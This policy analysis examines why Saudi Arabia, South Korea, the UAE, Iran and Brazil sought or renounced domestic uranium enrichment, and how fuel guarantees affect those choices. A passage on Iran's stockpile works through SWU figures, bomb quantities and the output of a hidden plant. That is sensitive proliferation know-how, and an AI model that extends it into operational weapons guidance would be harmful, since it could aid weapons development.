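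Under the agreement, enrichment in Saudi Arabia depends on a two-year joint study of whether it would make commercial sense, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains. The US Energy Department has said the study must also find that enrichment can be made safe. A critic interviewed in MBN's *No “Gold Standard,” No Israel Clause* (2026) argues that the deal still gives the Saudis a pathway to making nuclear fuel, which he calls the hardest step towards a bomb. Two side letters remain classified. The Arms Control Association thinks they probably contain more about cooperation on enrichment, so outsiders cannot easily judge how firm the conditions are.

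The Saudi agreement also differs from the Emirati one on inspections, because it does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. The bilateral safeguards appear to cover only the sites where Saudi Arabia cooperates with the United States, so they would not help much in finding a secret plant elsewhere.

The agreement's future became uncertain the day after the signing, when President Donald Trump said that Saudi Arabia would first have to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text sent to Congress on 24 August contains no such condition, but AGSI reports that White House officials still insist on it. The agreement was still before Congress in early December 2026, when two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, expected a vote within days on their resolution to block it. The resolution was unlikely to win majorities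 in both houses, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the new Democratic Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, so a fuel cutoff would not yet harm it. In the rule set out earlier, L is zero, and the insurance motive can only concern reactors it may build later. A fuel guarantee does not address the kingdom's two other apparent motives for enrichment. Its stated reason is industrial, to use its own uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said that the kingdom would have to follow if Iran obtained a nuclear weapon, which is evidence of hedging.

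### South Korea asks for the same

South Korea has 26 power reactors and exports reactors, but it buys all its enrichment abroad. In 1992 it agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. South Korea still has no enrichment plant, even though North Korea broke the agreement and built a nuclear arsenal.

Unlike the United Arab Emirates, South Korea did not renounce enrichment in its 123 agreement with the United States, renewed in 2015, but it needs American consent to enrich American uranium. Seoul wanted this consent in advance but did not get it, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (Kim 2026). The United States softened its position in October 2025, when Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed at a summit to work towards wider South Korean rights to enrich and reprocess.

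South Korea and the United States opened formal negotiations on the summit's agreements on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving much more slowly than expected, according to a column for the news agency Newspim (유, 2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*). After the Saudi agreement, Seoul wanted the same right to enrich uranium as Saudi Arabia (Noude, 2026, *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*). The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) made the same complaint of unequal treatment that developing states had made in Vienna, but on behalf of a rich American ally that had co-sponsored the IAEA bank.

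The governments do not appear to have announced an agreement on enrichment by early December. In late October an American official in Seoul said that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park (2026), *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korea could be an important customer for that capacity, so Washington also has a commercial reason to go slowly on an agreement.

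South Korea has a much stronger reason than Saudi Arabia or the Emirates to want enrichment as insurance against a fuel cutoff. The IAEA's entire fuel bank would supply South Korea's reactors for about two months. Its government may also want the option of building a bomb because of North Korea, and its public requests for enrichment would sound the same with either motive.

### Why the Emirates said yes

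A fuel guarantee cannot have persuaded the Emirates to give up enrichment, because its agreement with the United States took effect almost a year before even the Angarsk reserve was full. The Emirates did pledge money to the IAEA bank, so it presumably saw some value in a guarantee. But it secured its own fuel by signing ordinary supply contracts with six companies from several countries in 2012.

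The United Arab Emirates also gave up little that it would have wanted as insurance when it renounced enrichment. Its four reactors at Barakah have a capacity of about 5,600 megawatts, so a year without fuel would cost about $2.2 billion with electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour, as in the earlier example. If the government put the chance of a cutoff at 20%, an enrichment plant would be worth about $440 million to it as insurance. A plant large enough for these reactors would cost roughly $470 million to $700 million to build at American prices, before running costs and the damage to relations with Washington, so the government would have needed other strong motives to build one.

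While a fuel bank lowers p in the rule, the chance of a cutoff, the 123 agreement raised C, the cost of building, because a state that breaks its promise not to enrich puts its reactors, its supplies of parts and its relationship with its main military partner at risk. *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (Lovering, 2026) describes American nuclear exports since Eisenhower as an "elementary bargain" in which buyers got superior technology and accepted strict security standards and safeguards. The United States exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries. It could ask for a lot in return when it had few competitors, but today a buyer that dislikes American terms can turn to Russia or China.

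When the Emirates and Taiwan accepted, neither had an enrichment plant to close, and both wanted access to American nuclear technology and relied on the United States for their security. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the reactors from that of the alliance. Saudi Arabia also relied on American protection and wanted American reactors, yet it refused the same terms for years and eventually got better ones. The threat from Iran does not explain the difference by itself, because the Emirates is even closer to Iran. Saudi Arabia may have valued enrichment more, or it may have judged correctly that Washington would give way if it waited.

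The Saudi agreement may now undo the Emirati one. הכהן and נכטיגל (2026) reported in July, in *טראמפ בצרות* on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, that Abu Dhabi had invoked its clause and demanded the same terms as Saudi Arabia. Neither government appears to have confirmed this. If the Emirates does ask, Washington can refuse, which would leave the ally that accepted the strictest terms worse off than the one that held out, or agree, which would leave the Emirates free to build an enrichment plant.

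## Why did Iran insist on enriching its own uranium?

Iran has one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies its fuel. In February 2026 the United States offered to pay for ten years of reactor fuel if Iran stopped enriching uranium. Iran refused, as it had refused other offers since 2005, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked.

Iranian governments have long justified enrichment by pointing to how foreign suppliers treated Iran. In a diplomatic note published by the IAEA as *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran complained that others had cancelled valid contracts for power stations, illegally withheld nuclear material it had bought, and obstructed its rights as a shareholder in foreign nuclear companies. The main cases are the Bushehr power station, a research reactor in Tehran, and Eurodif, the French-led enrichment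 company. The evidence for Iran's complaints is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

### The stake in Eurodif

In 1974 the shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build Eurodif's plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran also acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif through its 40% share of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

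The Iranian ambassador Ali Soltanieh complained, correctly, that Iran had not received "even a gram" of uranium from the plant (Soltanieh (2006), in *Iran Going Nuclear?*), but Iran had broken the contract first. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power after the 1979 revolution, and Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying in the same year that the plant opened.

Eurodif and Sofidif sued and tried to seize the money France owed Iran on the loan. The case summary in *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) lists "repudiation of agreements by new regime in Iran" among the facts. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal held that state immunity protected the money, but France's highest civil court later allowed the companies' appeal, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*.

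France held on to Iran's $1 billion for years. In late 1986 it agreed to repay $330 million, and the two governments sent the dispute to arbitration (MEES's *Financial and Banking News*). French officials hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. That July, when a final settlement was almost ready to sign, its foreign minister asked for enriched uranium as part of it, and France refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cited French newspapers, which pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium. France also maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Under the settlement reached at the end of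 1991, Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion, including interest, and kept its indirect shareholding. In 2007 the French foreign ministry said that the 1991 accords gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology.

Iran cancelled its order, changed its mind, and then signed a settlement that did not include the uranium. The episode still shows that a shareholding is worth little if the host government objects. French law alone governed Eurodif, and France could decide whether a co-owner received anything. By 2007, France was blocking even Iran's dividends under UN sanctions.

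### Bushehr and the Tehran reactor

The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors at Bushehr in the 1970s. It withdrew in July 1979 and said Iran owed it $450 million. Other accounts attribute the withdrawal to American pressure, and the debt and the pressure may both have played a part. Iran had also ordered reactors from France. The summary of a related case, *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), also says that Iran repudiated the contracts.

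Iran's complaint about cancelled contracts is weak for 1979, because its new rulers did not want the power stations, but stronger for the years that followed. Iran decided in the early 1980s to resume its nuclear programme, but West Germany would not let the company finish the work, and the United States pressed other governments not to help. Iran finally signed a contract with Russia in 1995.

Iran's best argument comes from the Tehran research reactor. An American company built this small reactor in the 1960s to run on uranium enriched to 93%. Soltanieh writes that the United States had a contract to supply new fuel, but after 1979 it delivered nothing and kept the $2 million Iran had paid. The cutoff forced the reactor to shut down for several years. Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage at the time, and it is hard to imagine any government shipping bomb-grade uranium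 to Tehran then. Still, a political dispute had cut off fuel to a reactor under IAEA safeguards, which is the risk a supply guarantee is meant to cover. Argentina later converted the reactor to use fuel enriched to just under 20% and delivered a supply in 1993.

### The hidden programme

France's refusal in 1991 came too late to be the reason Iran began to work on enrichment. Iran admits that it received centrifuge parts and drawings from a foreign supply network in 1987, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The American cutoff and the trouble over Bushehr came early enough to have influenced the decision, but Iran had no working power reactor that could have used the enriched uranium.

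Iran kept this work secret. BASIC's *The IAEA and Iran* (2018) describes undeclared activities that lasted up to 18 years, on a far greater scale than anyone had suspected. In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA what was supposed to be a full history of its centrifuge research. The agency later learned that Iran had also received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge in 1994 and had worked on it.

The best-known secret was the enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. Soltanieh denies that Iran concealed it. He is right about the plant, because Iran's safeguards agreement at the time required it to send the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant, and Natanz had not reached that point. But states must declare nuclear material in any quantity, and Iran had already tested centrifuges with imported uranium at a workshop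 in Tehran in 1999 and 2002. An IAEA report of 2005 lists these tests among Iran's undeclared activities (Acronym Institute).

In its 2005 note, Iran said it had kept the work secret only to prevent further illegitimate restrictions. This is plausible, since the main exporters would have tried to block an open purchase. But a government that wanted the option of a bomb would also have kept the work secret.

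### What a cutoff would cost Iran

Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr does not depend on Iranian enrichment, because Russia supplies its fuel. Russia agreed to do so in 2005, while it was completing the reactor, and to take the used fuel back. It delayed the first delivery in 2007, officially because Iran was late with payments, but shipped the fuel that winter. The reactor now runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

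The Bushehr plant has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, so a year without fuel would cost about $400 million in lost electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour. Insurance against losing a year's supply would be worth no more than that, even if Iran were certain of the loss. Enriching has brought Iran years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns. The value of the capability apart from supply, V in the rule set out earlier, must therefore have been very large.

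Soltanieh would answer that Iran planned to build many more reactors. Its parliament had approved a plan for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, and with a fleet of that size, a one-year fuel cutoff would have cost about $8 billion. Insurance against a cutoff would have been a sensible motive for a programme that large, but Iran ended up with only one power reactor.

### Twenty years of offers

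Iran accepted two of the seven arrangements in this table.

| Date | Arrangement | What Iran would get | What Iran would give | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Russian joint venture | A share in enrichment in Russia | No enrichment at home | Iran refused |
| June 2006 | Proposal by six powers | Russian enrichment, a reserve of up to five years' fuel, help with reactors | A suspension of enrichment | Iran refused to suspend |
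| October 2009 | Fuel swap | About 120 kg of fuel for the Tehran reactor, after about a year | 1,200 kg of LEU, sent to Russia in one batch | Iran refused the terms |
| May 2010 | Declaration with Brazil and Turkey | 120 kg of fuel within a year | 1,200 kg of LEU, held in Turkey | Iran accepted; the United States and its partners did not |
| July 2015 | Nuclear deal with six powers | Sanctions relief and limited enrichment at home | A 3.67% ceiling, a small stock, inspections | Iran accepted; the United States left in 2018 |
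| May–June 2025 | Regional consortium | A share in a joint enrichment company | Eventually, no enrichment on its own soil | Iran wanted the plant in Iran |
| February 2026 | American free-fuel offer | Ten years of fuel at American expense | No enrichment | Iran refused |

#### Fuel from Russia, or partners in Iran

The European governments negotiating with Iran in 2004 were already willing to discuss assurances of supply, according to a British government paper on the FAS website. Russia then suggested that Iran keep some less sensitive stages of fuel production, such as conversion, and enrich its uranium through a joint venture on Russian soil. Javad Vaeedi, an Iranian security official, replied that Iran would welcome any proposal that did not "deprive Iran of any of the nuclear-fuel-cycle stages" (RFE/RL), a condition that ruled out the Russian proposal.

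In a June 2006 proposal that the UK government later published, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France and Germany offered Iran its own fuel bank, with up to five years' supply under IAEA supervision. This would have been a much better guarantee than any other buyer has had since. But Iran would have had to suspend enrichment before the details were settled, and it refused.

In March 2005 Iran also offered to limit its enrichment to low-enriched uranium and to the amount its power reactors might need in an emergency, to turn all the product into fuel rods immediately, and to let inspectors stay at the plants continuously. That September, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad invited foreign companies and governments to become partners in enrichment in Iran, and told the UN that fuel contracts were unreliable because suppliers often broke them for political reasons (Ahmadinejad 2005, *President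 of the Islamic Republic of Iran Dr. Mahmood Ahmadinejad speech*). Diplomats found the invitation too vague, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Iran’s President Refuses to Forgo Atomic Activities*).

Foreign partners would have made secret diversion harder, but Iran would still have had the centrifuges if it ever expelled the partners. The March proposal was more valuable because turning the enriched uranium into fuel rods would have left no stock of gas to enrich further. A state in a hurry to build a bomb would also have been unlikely to suggest it. European negotiators were asking Iran to stop enrichment completely and did not take up the proposal.

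#### The fuel swap of 2009

By 2009 the Tehran reactor was running short of its Argentine fuel, and Iran could not yet make the uranium enriched to 20% that it needed. On 1 October Iran agreed "in principle" to have some of its low-enriched uranium sent abroad for further enrichment and made into fuel, as Arms Control Wonk's *Geneva* (2009) reported that day. The IAEA then drafted terms under which Iran would ship 1,200 kg before the end of the year. Russia would enrich the uranium, France would make the fuel, and Iran would get it about a year after the shipment.

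Iran had about 1,800 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5% (Common Dreams' *The End of Obama's Vision of a Nuke-Free World* (2010)). The swap appealed to Washington because it would have left Iran with too little for a bomb. But Iran would have had to give up two thirds of its stock and then trust others for a year. *Can Iran Trust Russia and France With Its Uranium?* (2009) calls France the main obstacle, because of Eurodif and President Nicolas Sarkozy's threatening language.

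Iran asked to swap its low-enriched uranium for finished fuel simultaneously and on Iranian territory, which would have protected it against a broken promise. But the uranium would then have stayed in Iran until the fuel was ready, and the United States and its partners wanted it out quickly. Ahmadinejad's rivals at home also attacked the deal. In February 2010, Iran itself began enriching uranium to nearly 20%.

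#### The declaration with Brazil and Turkey

On 17 May 2010 Iran agreed to swap almost the same quantities with different partners. It would send 1,200 kg of LEU to Turkey within a month, rather than to a country it distrusted, and receive 120 kg of fuel within a year. The LEU would remain Iran's property under IAEA observation, and Turkey would return it if the other side broke the terms.

This time the United States and its partners said no. FAS's *Iran Fuel Negotiations* regards Iran's acceptance as a last-minute attempt to avoid UN sanctions and says the exchange had lost its value. Later in 2010 Iran's stock reached about 3,100 kg, so removing 1,200 kg would have left more than enough for a bomb. Neither version required Iran to stop enriching, so even after the original swap it would have replaced the material within about a year.

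Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20%, and said it would continue even if it received the fuel. The Security Council imposed new sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. Iranians could reasonably conclude that Washington had rejected terms close to those it had itself proposed, while Americans could reasonably conclude that Iran had agreed only once the terms no longer restrained it.

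#### The 2015 deal and the regional consortium

The 2015 deal worked for a while because it let Iran enrich. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, sent more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. It started enriching to 60% in April 2021, shortly after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

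In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium in which Iran and its Arab neighbours would enrich uranium together, but they could not agree on where to put the plant. The United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end, while Iran would accept foreign partners only if enrichment continued there. On 4 June, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal and argued that if Iran had nuclear power stations but could not enrich uranium, it would depend on the United States for fuel.

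The Washington Institute, an American think tank, considered a plant that foreigners would run as a "black box", with no Iranian access to the technology. It also warned that sharing an enrichment company has risks. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, one such company, and later passed them to Iran. By 2025 Iran already knew how to build centrifuges, so keeping a few more secrets from it would have helped only a little. Who would control a plant on Iranian soil in a crisis mattered more.

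Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about.

### The free-fuel offer

Talks resumed early in 2026, with Oman mediating. American officials have since described their offer in several ways. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, said it was for ten years without enrichment, with the United States paying for the fuel (Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’* (2026)). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently. She also listed sanctions relief and a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment (Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026)). In September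 Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, said the United States had offered to sell Iran uranium under an arrangement like the Emirates' (Dominican Republic Post's *Mike Waltz* (2026)).

These versions would have left Iran in different positions after ten years. If Iran had stopped enriching for only those ten years, its promise not to enrich would have expired along with the free fuel. If it had dismantled its plants for good, it would have had neither free fuel nor centrifuges in the eleventh year. All three officials were defending a war that had already begun, so their accounts of how reasonable the offer was call for some caution. Oman's foreign minister said that Iran had been ready to make unprecedented concessions when the attack came.

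The fuel was not worth much. Rauf expected a reload from the IAEA's bank to cost $40 million, so ten yearly reloads for Bushehr would cost about $400 million. By comparison, a draft peace deal that an Iranian news agency published in June would have released $24 billion of Iran's frozen assets, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Iran already had a supplier for Bushehr, and to accept American fuel, it would have had to rely on the government that had left the 2015 deal and bombed Iran's nuclear sites eight months earlier.

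Nor could Iran have turned to the IAEA's bank or the Angarsk reserve, because the agency's Board was considering safeguards issues about it.

### The stockpile since the war

The two sides stopped fighting in April 2026 and signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate on the nuclear programme and sanctions. An interim ceasefire agreement collapsed in July (Reuters, 2026, *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months*), and the 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. In September Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and resume nuclear talks within a week. Iran's conditions were that the United States lift its naval blockade and its sanctions on oil sales and reinstate a regional ceasefire (Ravid, 2026, *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*).

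Much of the argument is now about the uranium Iran enriched to 60%. The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025, the day the first bombing campaign began, and the agency cannot confirm how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)).

Uranium enriched to 60% has had about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%, by the method used earlier. Even an inefficient plant that left tails enriched to 20% could turn the 440.9 kg into about 250 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg each. Enriching the uranium for each bomb would take only about 56 SWU, compared with 4,800 SWU starting from natural uranium. A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, about 1% of what Bushehr needs, could enrich enough for one bomb every three weeks.

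There may be such a plant. Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and says it is "increasingly concerned" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

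Trump at first demanded that Iran hand over its uranium enriched to 60% to the United States. In May he said it could also be destroyed in Iran or at another acceptable place (Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). But Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called enriched uranium a national asset in November, and APA's *Tehran informs Moscow of decision to keep enriched uranium in Iran* (2026) reports that Iran has told Russia it will keep the uranium. Later that month, mediators could not rule out renewed fighting, because the talks had stalled over the stockpile (webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)).

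There was still no agreement in early December. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States but had not left the negotiating table (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

### Did the refusal show that Iran wanted a bomb?

Witkoff said Iran's rejection of free fuel showed the Americans "at that very moment" that it was keeping enrichment in order to make weapons. Iranian officials call enrichment a sovereign right, and Witkoff told Fox News that they had described the offer as "an assault on their dignity". He dismissed this as subterfuge, but Iran has used similar language for two decades. In a 2005 note, it called European incentives "demeaning" before it had received a final offer.

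Iran's refusal is weak evidence of its motive, because it had reason to refuse whether it wanted a weapons option or only distrusted the guarantor. Suppose an observer initially considers the two explanations equally likely. A state that only distrusts the United States might refuse such an offer 80% of the time, and a state that wants a weapons option 95% of the time. After the refusal, the observer should put the chance that Iran wanted a weapons option at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. These figures are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives a result close to 50%. Stronger evidence would be something that Iran would do under one explanation but not the other.

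Fear of a fuel cutoff doesn't explain why Iran enriched uranium to 60%, since Bushehr uses 4.5% uranium and the Tehran reactor just under 20%. Iran has no declared reactor that needs 60% uranium. Witkoff's claim that enrichment above 20% has no civilian purpose is too sweeping, because the Tehran reactor once ran on American fuel enriched to 93%. The 60% stock brought Iran close to having a bomb, and Witkoff says Iran's negotiators pointed out that it would be enough for 11 bombs.

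That is good evidence of hedging, though not of a decision to build a weapon. Iran held uranium enriched to 60% for more than four years before the first bombing campaign, with no confirmed enrichment to 90%, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that they did not think it was building a weapon. The stock was also a useful bargaining chip. Araghchi has suggested that before the February attack Iran offered to dilute it. A government set on making bombs as soon as possible would be unlikely to offer that, unless it was playing for time.

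Distrust of the United States cannot by itself explain Iran's insistence on enrichment. If that were the only obstacle, a Russian guarantee should have been enough. Iran relies on Russia for Bushehr's fuel, agreed in 2010 to let Turkey hold its LEU, and sent most of its stock to Russia in 2015. Yet it would not give up its centrifuges for either country, and it turned down the Russian joint venture long before Trump took office. Iran may distrust every foreign supplier, but then it is odd that it leaves its only power reactor dependent on one.

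Iran's demand for a plant on its own soil fits both explanations. A host government can seize a plant or expel its foreign partners, so the demand could suggest that Iran wanted more than secure fuel. But Iran had co-owned a plant abroad, Eurodif, and got no uranium from it, so a state that wanted only secure fuel might also have insisted on a plant at home.

A better test would be to offer Iran several years' worth of finished fuel assemblies for Bushehr, stored next to the reactor. No foreign government could cut off fuel that was already there, and it would be harder to use for a bomb than uranium gas. If Iran still insisted on enrichment, its reason would have to be something other than supply. The offer would not show whether that reason was pride or a wish to keep open the option of building a bomb, and pride has probably mattered too. Five months after asking Iran to stop enriching,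 the United States signed its agreement with Saudi Arabia without requiring the same.

The evidence suggests that Iran was hedging and also had good reason to distrust the offer, and that each motive strengthened the other. Iran kept enrichment below 4% while the 2015 deal held, and enriched to 60% only after the United States had left it. Iran's position on stopping enrichment is also not entirely fixed. Davenport and Rostampour report that in 2026 senior Iranian officials were willing to suspend enrichment, though not for the 20 years that Trump wanted.

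Mojtaba Khamenei, who became supreme leader during the war, reportedly opposes sending Iran's 60% enriched uranium abroad because he believes that would leave the country more vulnerable to attack. A fuel guarantee would not address that concern.

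## Why did Brazil build its own enrichment plant?

Brazil enriches uranium at Resende, 90 miles west of Rio de Janeiro. Like Iran, it developed its centrifuges in secret and says unreliable suppliers led it to do so. But unlike Iran, it disclosed the programme voluntarily, committed in its constitution to purely peaceful nuclear activities and let its main rival send inspectors. Brazil's history therefore shows more clearly what a state may want from enrichment besides a bomb.

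### Angra 1 and its fuel

Brazil wanted to enrich uranium long before it had a reactor that needed the fuel. In 1953–54 Admiral Álvaro Alberto bought centrifuges from the University of Göttingen in West Germany, but the United States had them seized before delivery, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*. In 1971 Brazil hired the American company Westinghouse to build its first power reactor, Angra 1, which was to run on American enriched uranium. Brazil had hoped to get sensitive technology along with the reactor, but it did not.

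The US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing fuel contracts in June 1974, leaving Brazil and other customers with only conditional promises. Many Brazilians concluded that the United States was unreliable and perhaps wanted to hold back their nuclear programme. In *Is Brazil Setting a Bad Example in Enriching Uranium?* (2007), the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg still described the episode as an interruption of supply.

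Angra 1 lost no fuel, because it did not start operating until 1982. Brazil had begun looking for another partner well before the suspension. In April 1971 its ambassador in Bonn, Paulo Nogueira Batista, advised the foreign minister to seek enrichment technology from France or West Germany, arguing that countries with their own enrichment would become "part of an oligopoly with obvious political implications". A Brazilian delegation toured West Germany in February 1973, and in April 1974 a confidential report to the president suggested West Germany as a partner. The American ambassador, John Crimmins, knew about these early contacts. He wrote in 1975 that he could not tell how much officials who already favoured the Germans had exaggerated the fuel problem (US State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*).

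The American export law of 1978 did more direct harm, because it stopped Westinghouse from selling enriched uranium to Brazil, which did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 1981 Vice President George Bush offered Brazil an exemption and assured its government that Congress could not block it, but a congressional staff member told the Multinational Monitor (1981) that Congress could. By then, Brazil had good reason to distrust an American promise, but it had already been working on its own centrifuges for three years.

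### The German deal

On 27 June 1975 Brazil and West Germany agreed to build eight reactors over 15 years, together with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The deal was worth about 12 billion marks and was the largest single export in German history (Bandarra 2021, *From Bonn with love*). Gall (1976) warned that it could start a new kind of rivalry among reactor sellers and so speed up the spread of nuclear weapons.

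Early drafts of the deal had included centrifuges. American officials pressed West Germany to take them out, and West Germany's treaty with its Urenco partners also restricted what it could pass on. Brazil instead got the jet nozzle process, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride, mixed with a much lighter gas, at high speed around a tightly curved wall. The heavier molecules press harder against the wall, and a sharp edge then splits the stream. Compressing so much gas takes a lot of electricity, and nobody had proved the method on an industrial scale. Some of those involved later suggested that the Brazilian negotiators had not understood the technical problems, or had seen no other way to get a deal.

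The United States also insisted on a safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA, which was stricter than Brazil had expected. President Carter then tried to stop the sale of the reprocessing plant. The programme suffered from delays and rising costs, and by the end of the 1970s cooperation had almost ceased. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, has ever operated, starting in 2000. Angra 3 is about 65% complete, and its future is still under discussion.

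According to the record of a February 1978 meeting, President Ernesto Geisel and his nuclear advisers complained about the jet nozzle method of enrichment, and about both the United States and Urenco as suppliers. They wanted a better method so much that Geisel and his foreign minister were prepared to consider joining the NPT, which Brazil had rejected as a limit on its sovereignty, in exchange for German centrifuges.

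American pressure thus kept Brazil from getting a centrifuge plant that inspectors would have monitored, and Brazil began a programme without inspectors that same year. The pressure may still have been sensible, because Brazil was interested in nuclear explosives at the time and its engineers could have copied the German machines for a second, secret plant, much as Pakistan used designs stolen from Urenco.

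### The navy's centrifuges

In 1978, Brazil began what Brazilians call the "parallel" or "autonomous" programme, which was free of international safeguards. The Wilson Center describes its aims as enrichment, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. Brazil bought equipment and know-how on the international black market and cooperated with Iraq, China and Argentina. The navy developed the centrifuges with a research institute in São Paulo. Outsiders generally consider this a weapons programme. For *An Evolving Identity*, Kassenova (2014) interviewed Brazilian officials and experts over two years and found that they still disagreed about whether it was one.

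In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium. He had told Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, beforehand. The two countries were rivals, both had worked on enrichment in secret, and neither belonged to the NPT, so each had reason to fear the other's intentions.

Brazil's 1988 constitution allows nuclear activities only for peaceful purposes. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December the two governments and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material, and it took effect in March 1994 (IAEA). Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

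ABACC lets Brazil and Argentina each directly monitor the plants in the other country that would otherwise worry them most, which no fuel guarantee does. It made the option of building weapons less valuable to both countries without requiring either to give up enrichment.

The Brazilian navy kept enriching uranium even after February 1996, when the navy minister announced the suspension of the submarine project, according to Nuclear Engineering International. So the programme continued after the rivalry with Argentina had ended and, for a time, without its main military purpose. Brazil may have valued the technology for its own sake, or the navy may not have wanted to lose its engineers and budget. Kassenova does count the navy's bureaucratic interests among the reasons for the submarine.

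### What inspectors could see at Resende

The civilian plant at Resende belongs to Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), the state nuclear fuel company, and uses the navy's centrifuges. Kassenova writes that Brazil is the only country without nuclear weapons whose military leases enrichment technology to its civilian programme.

IAEA inspectors who visited the unfinished plant in April 2004 could not see many of the centrifuge components. Brazil said it was protecting trade secrets that had taken 20 years of research and $1 billion to develop, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). The agency wanted to see more of the machines to be sure nobody was diverting uranium.

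On 19 October IAEA inspectors saw the pipes and valves of the centrifuges, while panels hid other components. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA had accepted this compromise by late November. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

The compromise is fairly reasonable because inspectors could see the piping, which is the main difference between a cascade for weapons and one for reactor fuel. They can also measure the uranium that enters and leaves. The rotor's design matters mostly to competitors, though hiding the machines makes it harder to estimate how much a plant could produce.

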